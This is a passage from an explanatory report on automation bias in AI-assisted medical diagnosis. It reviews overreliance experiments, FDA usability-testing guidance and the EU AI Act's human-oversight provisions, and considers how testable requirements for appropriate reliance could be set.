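Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so the overreliance rate was about 42%. In the first block, participants relied on the AI too little. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its nine right answers, depending on how many participants caught its one mistake.

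After the experiment, six participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

A requirement based on this might be: "At least 80% of physicians shall report a fault within 20 cases of the tool's accuracy falling below 70%." The participants would have failed by a wide margin. But the test would have to be fairer than the experiment. Testers should tell users to look out for faults and let them report faults as they work, because answers to a question at the end depend on memory, and the question's wording can triple the result. The test also needs a group whose tool keeps working. Everyone in the experiment had a failing AI, so some of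 the 37.5% may have said yes because the question suggested it. The requirement would also need to limit false reports, just as a requirement that limits overreliance must also limit underreliance.

The decline in the AI's accuracy was hard to see because the participants didn't learn the correct answers as they went along, so their main evidence was how often the AI disagreed with them. If a physician is right with frequency *h*, the AI is right with frequency *a* and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a* of yes-or-no cases. A physician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the AI on about 2.6 of the ten cases in the first block, 4.4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the fourth. The increase from 2.6 to 4.4 could easily be chance. Eight disagreements in ten should be obvious, but only to a physician who keeps an independent opinion.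 Overreliance therefore hides the decline, because the more a physician defers to the AI, the fewer disagreements there are to notice.

A hospital that checks the tool against confirmed diagnoses can detect a decline in accuracy much more easily than a physician can. In 200 checked cases, a tool with 96% accuracy makes about 8 errors and a tool with 60% accuracy makes about 80. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that providers and hospitals share accountability because they can monitor many cases at once, while physicians treat patients under time pressure. A requirement to detect gradual decline is better applied to the organisation's monitoring, with a stated sample size and alarm level. However, confirmed diagnoses can take months to arrive, and until then physicians may be the only check.

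Schlicker and colleagues also propose two criteria for successful oversight. People and AI together should either do better than the AI alone, or do no worse than people alone. The participants fell short of the AI in the first block, and of their unaided performance in the other three. They would therefore fail every block if a requirement demanded both criteria, but would apparently pass every block if either were enough. They would pass even the block in which the AI was always wrong, because they scored 58% and the AI scored 0%. Since people can easily outperform a tool that is never right, the second criterion seems more useful when the tool is failing.

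### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that users have to think for themselves. In its most common form, users must record their own answer before seeing the system's advice. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment did this and could then revise their answers. The other half saw the AI's recommendation first. The researchers expected the group that answered first to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

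Judging the sounds before seeing the AI's recommendation showed no overall benefit. In the last block, those who judged first were right on 52.08% of the sounds, against 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their overreliance rates were therefore about 48% and 35%.

Their accuracy before seeing the advice stayed stable across the four blocks, but many switched from right answers to wrong ones after seeing it. Their confidence in their first answers also declined, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves whenever the AI disagreed. If so, forcing them to commit to an answer first made each disagreement more visible, and they wrongly took it as a sign of their own error.

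In contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when doctors first read an explanation written by a language model. The tasks were different, and a persuasive paragraph may anchor a reader more than the single word "abnormal" does. The heart-sound result also comes from 24 people in each group and a block with an unusual extra fault, so it is not enough to conclude that judging first is harmful.

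This evidence still counts against assuming that a requirement such as "users shall record their own assessment first" will reduce overreliance. A tester could easily confirm that the software hides its advice until the user has answered, but would need a separate test with the particular tool to find out whether this reduces overreliance. The requirement may be worth including for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take extra time.

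### Physicians trained to question AI

Organisations can document training more easily than any other remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

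Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. The flawed set's results include three cases with good advice. If the whole adjusted difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

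All of these physicians would have met a requirement for 20 hours of AI training, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. A certificate of attendance therefore can't replace a test with wrong advice. The course may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is some evidence for a system-behaviour requirement such as "the tool shall display a warning when other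 models rate the advice as unreliable". However, the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped. Researchers had also inserted the errors, and other models may be worse at spotting mistakes they would have made themselves.

### The same wrong advice from a colleague

In a reply to the 2025 trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Nobody in the trial received the flawed recommendations from a human, so the trial can't show that the physicians erred because the advice came from a machine. A confident colleague or an outdated textbook might mislead a doctor just as easily.

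Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already made such a comparison in an experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Some participants read that it came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

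Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they still followed it. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though not conclusively. An experiment can miss a modest difference, and changing the label tests only the effect of what people believe about the source. A real AI system may also write more fluently than a colleague, answer instantly and give advice on every case. Gaube et al. note that real colleagues can discuss a case and express doubt.

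Whether a test needs a human-advice group depends on what the tester wants to claim, and the same is true of other comparison groups:

| Comparison group | What the difference shows | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | How many errors the wrong advice adds | The brain-scan experiment |
| Right AI advice | The harm from wrong advice plus the loss of good advice | The 2025 trial in Pakistan |
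| The same wrong advice, labelled as human | Whether people respond to the AI label or to advice in general | Gaube and colleagues |

A requirement that limits how much wrong advice doctors accept does not need the human group, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment is no better off if a colleague would also have misled the doctor. The human group is necessary if someone claims that automation bias caused the errors, or proposes to fix them by making the tool seem less like a machine.

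The rate at which doctors accept wrong advice from colleagues can also help set the threshold for AI advice. If radiologists accept 30% of the wrong labels they get from colleagues, a 10% limit for an AI tool would require them to be far more sceptical than they normally are. A hospital might still want that limit, since one tool can repeat the same mistake in thousands of patients, but it should recognise how demanding the limit is.

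The no-advice group is harder to leave out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes one in a study of 13 family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in an adjusted 55.8% of consultations if they could see it, and in 38.8% if they couldn't. More than two thirds of the apparent overreliance would therefore have occurred without the assistant. The remaining 17 points might be its effect, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The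 researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

*Do as AI say* raises the possibility of setting the requirement for each doctor instead of the group. Gaube and colleagues classed 28% of the radiologists as "susceptible" because they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Another 28% were right every time despite the wrong advice. These figures are weak evidence of a sharp divide between gullible and critical doctors, because each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of being misled each time, about 25% would have been misled twice and 25% not at all, which is close to the actual result. To certify individual doctors, a hospital would need many more wrong-advice trials per person, for the reasons given in the sample-size calculation above.

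### From the laboratory to the hospital

None of these experiments involved decisions about patients awaiting treatment. The advice was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The error rate was 25% in the chest X-ray experiment, 30% in the main set of mammograms, and 50% in both the 2025 trial and the full set of heart sounds. Such frequent errors may have made the doctors more cautious, as in the X-ray example. At work, fatigue and time pressure could also make them check less.

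Other differences could make the laboratory results look worse than practice. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had read in the clinic. On average they did significantly better in the clinic, and their results there varied less among readers. The comparison didn't involve AI advice, but it suggests that people may take less care when nothing depends on the answer. If readers fail a laboratory test, the provider could reasonably argue that those readers would do better at work, and a hospital could reply that the test was easier than work because the readers were rested and expected mistakes. We can't tell from the existing experiments which effect is larger.

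The measured harm from wrong advice also depends on which errors are tested. In *Do as AI say*, wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart. In the family-doctor experiment, the assistant made its own mistakes, so nobody could pick easy or hard ones, but the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. Ideally, wrong-advice trials would use a random sample of the errors that the tool has made in ordinary use.

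In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls a finding a "signal" if it rests on a single study or on a design such as a simulated reading experiment, and "demonstrated" only if it comes from stronger studies with a suitable comparison. He concludes that the research on harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for the percentages, so a requirement shouldn't use 19.8% or 58.33% as the performance to expect from doctors. The evidence that wrong advice can mislead qualified doctors is stronger, because it comes from several countries, tasks and kinds of advice.

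Testing is also difficult because trainees are easier to recruit than senior doctors but may respond differently to incorrect advice. In the heart-sound experiment, 46% of the participants had no professional experience. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, cites studies in which experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice, which agrees with the mammography results. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, though only 11 of their 48 participants were experienced doctors. A provider would therefore have to show that students can stand in for specialists in tests of its own tool, or recruit specialists.

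## Usability testing of medical devices

Regulators already expect companies that make infusion pumps, defibrillators and other medical devices to test them with the kinds of people who will use them. The main international standard for this usability engineering is IEC 62366-1. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many devices before sale, gives similar advice in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, mainly to bring its definitions closer to IEC 62366-1 and related standards. The guidance's core expectations did not change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

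The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law. But under US quality rules, many manufacturers must include usability among their design requirements, according to the FDA's public briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

### From hazards to a final test

The manufacturer starts by describing the users, the settings and the user interface, which includes everything that users see, hear or touch, even the packaging and training materials. These details affect whether people can use the device. For example, some people who manage their own diabetes have damaged eyesight or nerves, so they may struggle to use a glucose meter with small print and stiff buttons.

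Next, the manufacturer looks for use-related hazards, which are ways people could cause harm by misreading, misunderstanding or mishandling the device. It breaks the use of the device into tasks, studies known problems with similar devices, and watches and interviews users. For each task, it records the possible errors, the harm they could cause and the measures that should prevent them. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, including "compromised medical care". The FDA bases this decision on how severe the harm could be, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine in advance.

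Manufacturers run formative tests while the design is still changing. Participants may try a prototype on a mannequin while thinking aloud, and the manufacturer fixes what confuses them. The FDA prefers changes that make an error impossible, such as connectors that don't fit the wrong port. It ranks alerts and other protective measures second, and manuals and training last, because people forget their training and may not have the manual at hand.

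One of the FDA's examples of safer design is automating a task that people often get wrong. An AI tool that reads X-rays does this, but it also gives its users the new task of catching its mistakes.

The last step is a validation test of the finished design. IEC 62366-1 calls it a summative evaluation, and Chen (2026), in *IEC 62366 Usability Engineering for Medical Devices*, lists it among the standard's main elements, along with formative evaluation and a file that documents the work. The FDA's conditions for this test are fairly strict:

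- Participants must represent the real users, so the company's own employees can't normally take part.
- They perform every critical task, under realistic conditions, and the manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand.
- They get the same training as real users, with a gap before the test so that they have time to forget some of it.
- They don't think aloud, because people don't do that at work. Interviewers ask them about their errors and difficulties afterwards, in neutral terms.

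### Use error and abnormal use

In 2016, the FDA defined a use error as a user's action or omission that the manufacturer didn't expect and that led to a result the user didn't expect, where the result did or could cause harm and device failure wasn't its only cause. Calling something a use error doesn't mean the user is to blame. For example, if a nurse permanently switches off an alarm while trying to pause it, the manufacturer has to examine the button's design.

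Manufacturers don't have to design against abnormal use. The 2016 guidance described it as intentional behaviour, amounting to a violation, recklessness or sabotage, that reasonable interface design could not control. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the 2026 revision limits the term to deliberate departures from normal use that the manufacturer can't reasonably do more to prevent through the interface.

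Both parts of the definition have to apply, so a deliberate act isn't automatically abnormal use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, several people testing a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA still treats this as a use error, and the manufacturer has to explain why changing the design further would not help.

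Overreliance caused by automation bias counts as a use error, which the provider has to deal with, because automation bias is a known human tendency. A radiographer who accepts a wrong label because the tool is usually right is not deliberately breaking a rule.

A radiographer who stops opening the X-rays and accepts every label to finish early is harder to classify. The radiographer is acting deliberately, but the provider could have made the tool withhold its label until the X-ray was opened. The FDA's list of use-related hazards includes "inappropriate user habits" that the manufacturer anticipated and could have reduced. The provider would have a stronger case for calling the behavior abnormal use if the radiographer had installed a separate program to click "accept" automatically. Whether a behavior counts as abnormal use determines what a manufacturer must address to get a device approved,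 but a court may divide responsibility for an injury differently.

### What 15 users can detect

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If both nurses and patients will operate a device, the test should include at least 30 people. The minimum of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with different levels of experience used the same software. Samples of 15 people encountered 97% of the known problems on average, and 90% in the worst sample. Samples of five encountered 86% on average but only 55% in the worst sample.

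If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of 15 people encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵:

| Share of users affected | Chance that at least one of 15 encounters it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 46% |
| 10% | 79% | 21% |
| 20% | 96% | 4% |
| 30% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Faulkner's average of 97% is about what this formula gives for problems that each affect a fifth of users. The FDA cautions that such formulas assume every user is equally likely to have a given problem, even though users differ in skill and experience.

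Fifteen people are a sensible minimum for finding design faults. A confusing button tends to cause many users to make mistakes, and seeing one such mistake may be enough to reveal the cause. In Faulkner's data, doubling the sample to 30 raised the share of faults found by only about two percentage points.

The same test measures overreliance poorly. If each of 15 radiographers sees one wrong label, at least one of them will probably accept it whether the true overreliance rate is 5% or 30%, so a single acceptance hardly distinguishes a good group from a bad one. If nobody accepts a wrong label, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 18%, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 5%. Even the shortest test of a 10% limit needs 29 trials, as calculated earlier.

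Showing each person more wrong labels helps, but not enough. If 15 people each see 12, there are 180 trials. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, these are equivalent to about 56 independent trials. The fairer test of a 10% limit needed 183, and 15 people could never provide the equivalent of more than 75, however many images they read.

### Analysing failures instead of counting them

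The FDA calls validation "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise" and does not use it to compare error rates with a numerical limit. A pass percentage could hide a dangerous fault. If 14 of 15 participants set up a dialysis machine correctly and one swaps the containers of fresh and used fluid, the success rate is 93%. A manufacturer that needed only 90% would have no reason to find out that identical connectors made the swap possible, or to replace them with connectors that prevent it.

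Instead, the manufacturer has to find the cause of each error, including "close calls" in which the user recovers in time. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. Interviews reveal that the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake.

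Sometimes the test itself causes the error. A participant might not check a component's expiry date because it didn't occur to them that a test would include expired parts. The FDA accepts such explanations, but warns that many of them may mean the test was too unrealistic. A provider could similarly argue that radiographers accepted wrong labels because no patient was at risk. It would then need to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

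If serious errors remain, the manufacturer must show that reducing them further is impossible or impractical, and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A promise to add a warning or more training is not enough without new test data. The manufacturer also cannot put off a feasible design change until the next version. These rules are useful for AI tools, because the instruction to verify every prompt helped little in Skitka's experiments.

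The FDA's approach can be stricter than a numerical limit. A provider whose users accept 3% of wrong labels would pass a 10% limit, but the FDA would still expect it to reduce that rate if it reasonably could. The approach can also be more lenient, because a tool whose users accept 40% of wrong labels might be approved if the provider persuaded reviewers that it could do nothing more to reduce the rate and that the tool helped patients overall. The outcome depends on the reviewers' judgment, so two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same data.

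### Rejecting a wrong label as a critical task

The FDA's examples already include a case of underreliance, in which a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because the device has given many false alarms. The FDA suggests reducing the false alarms, emphasising the warning in the manual and covering the problem in training. The same method can deal with overreliance.

For the X-ray tool, the provider could list "reject a wrong label" as a critical task, since a patient with an unnoticed fracture may not get treatment. Accepting a wrong label would be a use error if a competent reader could have seen the mistake, because the tool's failure would then not be the sole cause. If nobody could have seen the mistake on the image, the problem is the tool's accuracy.

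An ordinary validation test might have 15 radiographers work at their usual pace through X-rays, some of which an AI tool has labelled wrongly. In the interviews, one might explain that she accepted a wrong label because she didn't notice the low-confidence warning, another that he ignored the warning because it appears on half the images, and a third that she had reached the same conclusion as the tool. An overreliance rate alone would not distinguish these reasons, and the provider would respond differently to each, for example by moving the warning, showing it less often or improving the training.

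However, people can't always explain their errors, and a reader influenced by automation bias may sincerely believe that she checked the image properly. The provider would therefore need a group that reads the same images without the tool. To test a numerical limit as well, it would have to expand the study considerably:

| | Ordinary validation test | Test that also sets a limit on overreliance |
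|---|---|---|
| Readers | At least 15 per user group | About 49, using the earlier assumptions |
| Wrong labels | Enough to observe the critical task | 12 per reader, among 240 images |
| Right labels | Part of a realistic setting | Also used to measure underreliance |
| Comparison | Not usually needed | Readers without the tool |
| Result | Causes of errors and remaining risk | The same, plus rates to compare with limits |

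The provider would also have to repeat the test when the tool's mistakes change, even if its screen looks the same.

Current FDA practice doesn't necessarily require a company to repeat usability testing after it changes a device's algorithm. Guidance that took effect in August 2026 sorts applications into three categories, and only the highest calls for a full report with validation results. At the FDA's briefing, an official gave the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the company changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users, setting, training or labelling, it can submit a short summary. The sample wording in the FDA's slides includes the statement that "no additional human factors test data is provided".

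That is reasonable if the concern is whether users can find the right button. It is less reasonable for overreliance, because a better algorithm may make fewer but subtler mistakes, and readers may accept more of them. The officials stressed that the categories determine what a company submits, not how much testing it should do. Even so, FDA reviewers might never see whether readers coped with the new version's errors.

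The maker of a new X-ray tool could also avoid submitting validation results. If a device has critical tasks, the company decides whether to submit them by considering the interface's history and complexity and whether existing safeguards are adequate. The FDA's example of a new device that doesn't require these results is a simple blood lancet similar to others already on sale. A provider might argue that a one-word label beside an X-ray is just as simple, although the difficult part is judging whether the label is right. Reviewers could disagree, since one official said that AI keeps changing what counts as complex. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) predicts that more devices may need a validation study under the new system.

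### Manageable errors on the flight deck

Aviation regulators also accept that trained people make mistakes. The European rule CS 25.1302 and its counterpart in the US Federal Aviation Regulations, FAR 25.1302, require flight-deck equipment on large aeroplanes to help the crew manage, as far as practicable, the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. In practice, the crew should be able to notice and correct an error, or the design should limit its effects. The rules exclude malicious and reckless acts, much as the FDA excludes abnormal use, and they set no limit on how often pilots may make errors.

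For the X-ray tool, a similar rule might require that readers can reopen a case and correct a label before the report reaches the surgeon. The tool might also have to flag an accepted "no fracture" label when the patient's notes describe a visibly deformed wrist. A tester can check both of these system behaviours without estimating an overreliance rate, but they would help only if somebody noticed the mistake in time.

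### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Not all medical software goes through FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The X-ray tool analyses images, so it remains a device even if it explains every label perfectly.

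The condition about independent review comes close to a requirement for appropriate reliance. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing the software's purpose, inputs, general method, data and validation results in plain language. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the user is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also says that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

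The FDA's definition of automation bias, which covers errors of both commission and omission, is the same as in the 2022 guidance, which Innolitics reproduces. But the agency changed several related passages in January 2026:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main discussion of automation bias | Under the condition that software must support a decision, not direct it | Under the condition about independent review |
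| A single recommendation | May make automation bias more likely, and makes the software a device | No statement about bias; the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
| Usability testing | Developers may need it "in some cases" | Unchanged |

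Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that software giving a single recommendation still doesn't meet the legal conditions. The FDA has chosen not to regulate some of this software, and could change its mind. Its policy of not regulating covers, for example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger, who are lawyers, generally welcome the clearer rules on disclosure, but warn that risk scores could endanger patients if developers haven't validated them properly.

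The 2022 warning about single recommendations was a claim about human behaviour, and its removal from the guidance is not evidence against it. A developer could test the claim by showing some doctors one wrong recommendation and others a list that includes the same recommendation. But under the new policy, some of this software can reach doctors without the FDA reviewing any such evidence.

The independent-review condition also concerns what the software allows doctors to do, not what they do. A doctor can have a clear explanation on screen and still accept a wrong recommendation. In the experiment with several kinds of data described earlier, participants overrode wrong advice slightly less often when it came with explanations.

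A usability test could narrow this gap. The developer might give 15 doctors a recommendation based on an obviously wrong laboratory value, show the value on the screen and see who notices the error. If most miss it, the display probably needs to change. If all 15 notice, the developer has good evidence that doctors can find the value, but not that they will keep checking after months of correct recommendations.

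## The EU rule on human oversight and its draft standard

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Unlike the FDA's usability guidance, the Act is binding. It also mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that to their knowledge no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain the mention. An opinion from the European Parliament referred to experiments on automation bias, but the final text does not.

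### What Articles 14 and 26 demand

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint it in full in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must choose the overseers, the people who watch over the system in use.

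| Provision | Demand | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | System behaviour, or joint outcome if "effectively" means that oversight prevents harm |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Joint outcome, with no threshold |
| 14(4)(a) and (c) | Overseers can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output | System behaviour (displays) and process (instructions) |
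| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias | Process or system behaviour, depending on the method |
| 14(4)(d) and (e) | Overseers can ignore, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | System behaviour |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (remote biometric identification, with exceptions) | Process |
| 26(2) | The deployer gives oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority", and supports them | Process |

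These provisions concern what overseers are able to do, and none of them limits how often users may accept wrong output. The X-ray tool can satisfy Article 14(4)(d) if it has a working "reject" button, even if its readers never press it.

Article 14(4)(b) is also far from a testable requirement as defined earlier. It identifies a population, the overseers, but gives no conditions of use, threshold or test method, and the awareness it calls for is a state of mind. The provider has to enable that awareness only "as appropriate and proportionate", and "appropriate" is on INCOSE's list of words to avoid. A law that covers both exam marking and X-rays could hardly set one threshold for every use, so it leaves the details to technical standards.

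These duties don't apply yet. In May 2026 the Council and the Parliament amended the Act, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product safety laws. A medical device such as the X-ray tool would normally belong to the second group.

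Some systems may be exempt from the duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still influence the person who makes it, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the system goes on sale. They suggest requiring providers to consider the safeguards in Article 14(4)(b) before using this exception.

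### Causes the provider doesn't control

The Act makes only the provider explicitly responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, because EU product safety law focuses on whoever puts the product on the market. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier found in the psychological literature:

| Cause | Who can change it |
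|---|---|
| Screen design, the way the system presents information, the instructions | Provider |
| Workload, working environment, training, accountability for results | Deployer |
| Tiredness, conscientiousness | Partly the deployer, which sets the hours and selects the staff |

A provider can move a warning to a better place on the screen, but it can't hire more radiographers for an understaffed hospital. The deployer also decides who uses the tool, and readers' experience matters, as in the mammography experiment.

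Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias, as far as they control its causes. Article 26(2) doesn't mention the bias, but they read its requirement of competence, training and support together with Article 14. They call this interpretation plausible, though a court could reject it. A hospital might then argue that it had complied by choosing qualified readers, even if they had too little time to look at the images properly.

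Laux and Ruschemeier think a sentence in the manual warning users that they may rely on the tool too much would not satisfy Article 14. The article requires oversight to be effective, and they would interpret this as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. They expect some providers to try the warning alone, which would be the easiest option.

Awareness alone probably isn't enough. In Skitka's second flight experiment, students who had learned about automation errors obeyed fewer wrong prompts, but still far more than a 10% limit would allow.

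The focus on awareness also leaves out some promising measures. A lighter workload, or a screen that hides the tool's label until the reader has opened the X-ray, may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the wording unnecessarily narrow for this reason.

### Proving automation bias

Courts often have to establish what someone was thinking, for instance when they decide whether a crime was intentional. Laux and Ruschemeier think this is necessary under Article 14 too, because oversight has to be effective, though a provider might argue that the article only requires it to make awareness possible. They suggest that if automation bias occurs, this could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty, which can lead to a substantial fine.

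This would bring the rule closer to a user-behaviour requirement, but the inference is weak. Skitka's students still made many of the errors they had learned about, and a reader who has never heard of automation bias may check every image out of habit.

It is also difficult to show that the bias occurred at all, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision is rarely enough to do so. In the X-ray example, readers accepted 15 wrong labels, but they had already given the same wrong answer on 10 of those images before seeing the tool's label. An investigator who picks one of the 15 at random therefore has only a one-in-three chance of finding a case where the label changed the reader's mind.

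A larger sample would help. Readers in the example are wrong on 20% of these images without the tool and 30% with it. An investigator would need about 230 independent readings with the tool and 230 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with 95% confidence. Laux and Ruschemeier think such re-enactments would usually cost too much and take too long for a legal case. A standard psychological test for automation bias might one day be cheaper, but they note that psychologists still argue about how well the Implicit Association Test, a well-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

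They therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the system's records. If the records show that a radiographer approved 300 X-rays in ten minutes, an expert could be fairly sure that the radiographer wasn't checking them. This would be evidence of how the radiographer worked, but it wouldn't show that any particular patient would have got the right diagnosis if the radiographer had checked.

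For many high-risk systems, people don't agree on what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider considers the selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The selection is unfair by the provider's measure, but the overseer may reasonably judge it fair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU courts have relied more on context than on statistics when deciding what counts as discrimination, so the provider's measure doesn't settle the legal question either. If the overseer accepts the list, a tester can't say whether this was overreliance without choosing a definition of fairness.

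Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, deals more directly with how much people rely on a system. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision if the final decision on a loan depends decisively on it, even when a person formally makes the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under this test. However, the test concerns only how strongly the score influences the outcome. A bank clerk who always followed a perfectly accurate score would be relying on it appropriately in the sense used here, but the clerk's decisions might still count as automated.

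### Making users too suspicious

Article 14 warns against relying on AI too much but doesn't mention relying on it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that this gives providers an incentive to make overseers suspicious, for example by having the system express doubt about its own output. The opposite of automation bias is what psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

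Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool adds a warning to every label. Readers now accept only 2 of the 50 wrong labels instead of 15, so their overreliance rate falls from 30% to 4%. But they also reject 190 of the 950 right labels instead of 95. They are now right on 48 + 760 = 808 images, compared with 890 before the warning and 860 without the tool. The provider could present the 4% as proof that it had dealt with automation bias, although the readers would do better without the tool.

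Such overcorrection harms the deployer and the people affected by the decisions, in this case patients who need extra scans or go home with an undetected fracture. Laux and Ruschemeier see a possible justification for the Act's one-sidedness, which is that legislators may prefer occasional human errors to a gradual shift of decisions from people to machines. This preference is easier to accept in a court or a benefits office than in an X-ray department, where patients mainly want the right diagnosis. Article 14(2) also provides a counterargument, because oversight is meant to minimise risks to health and worse diagnoses increase them.

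### Requiring providers to follow the research

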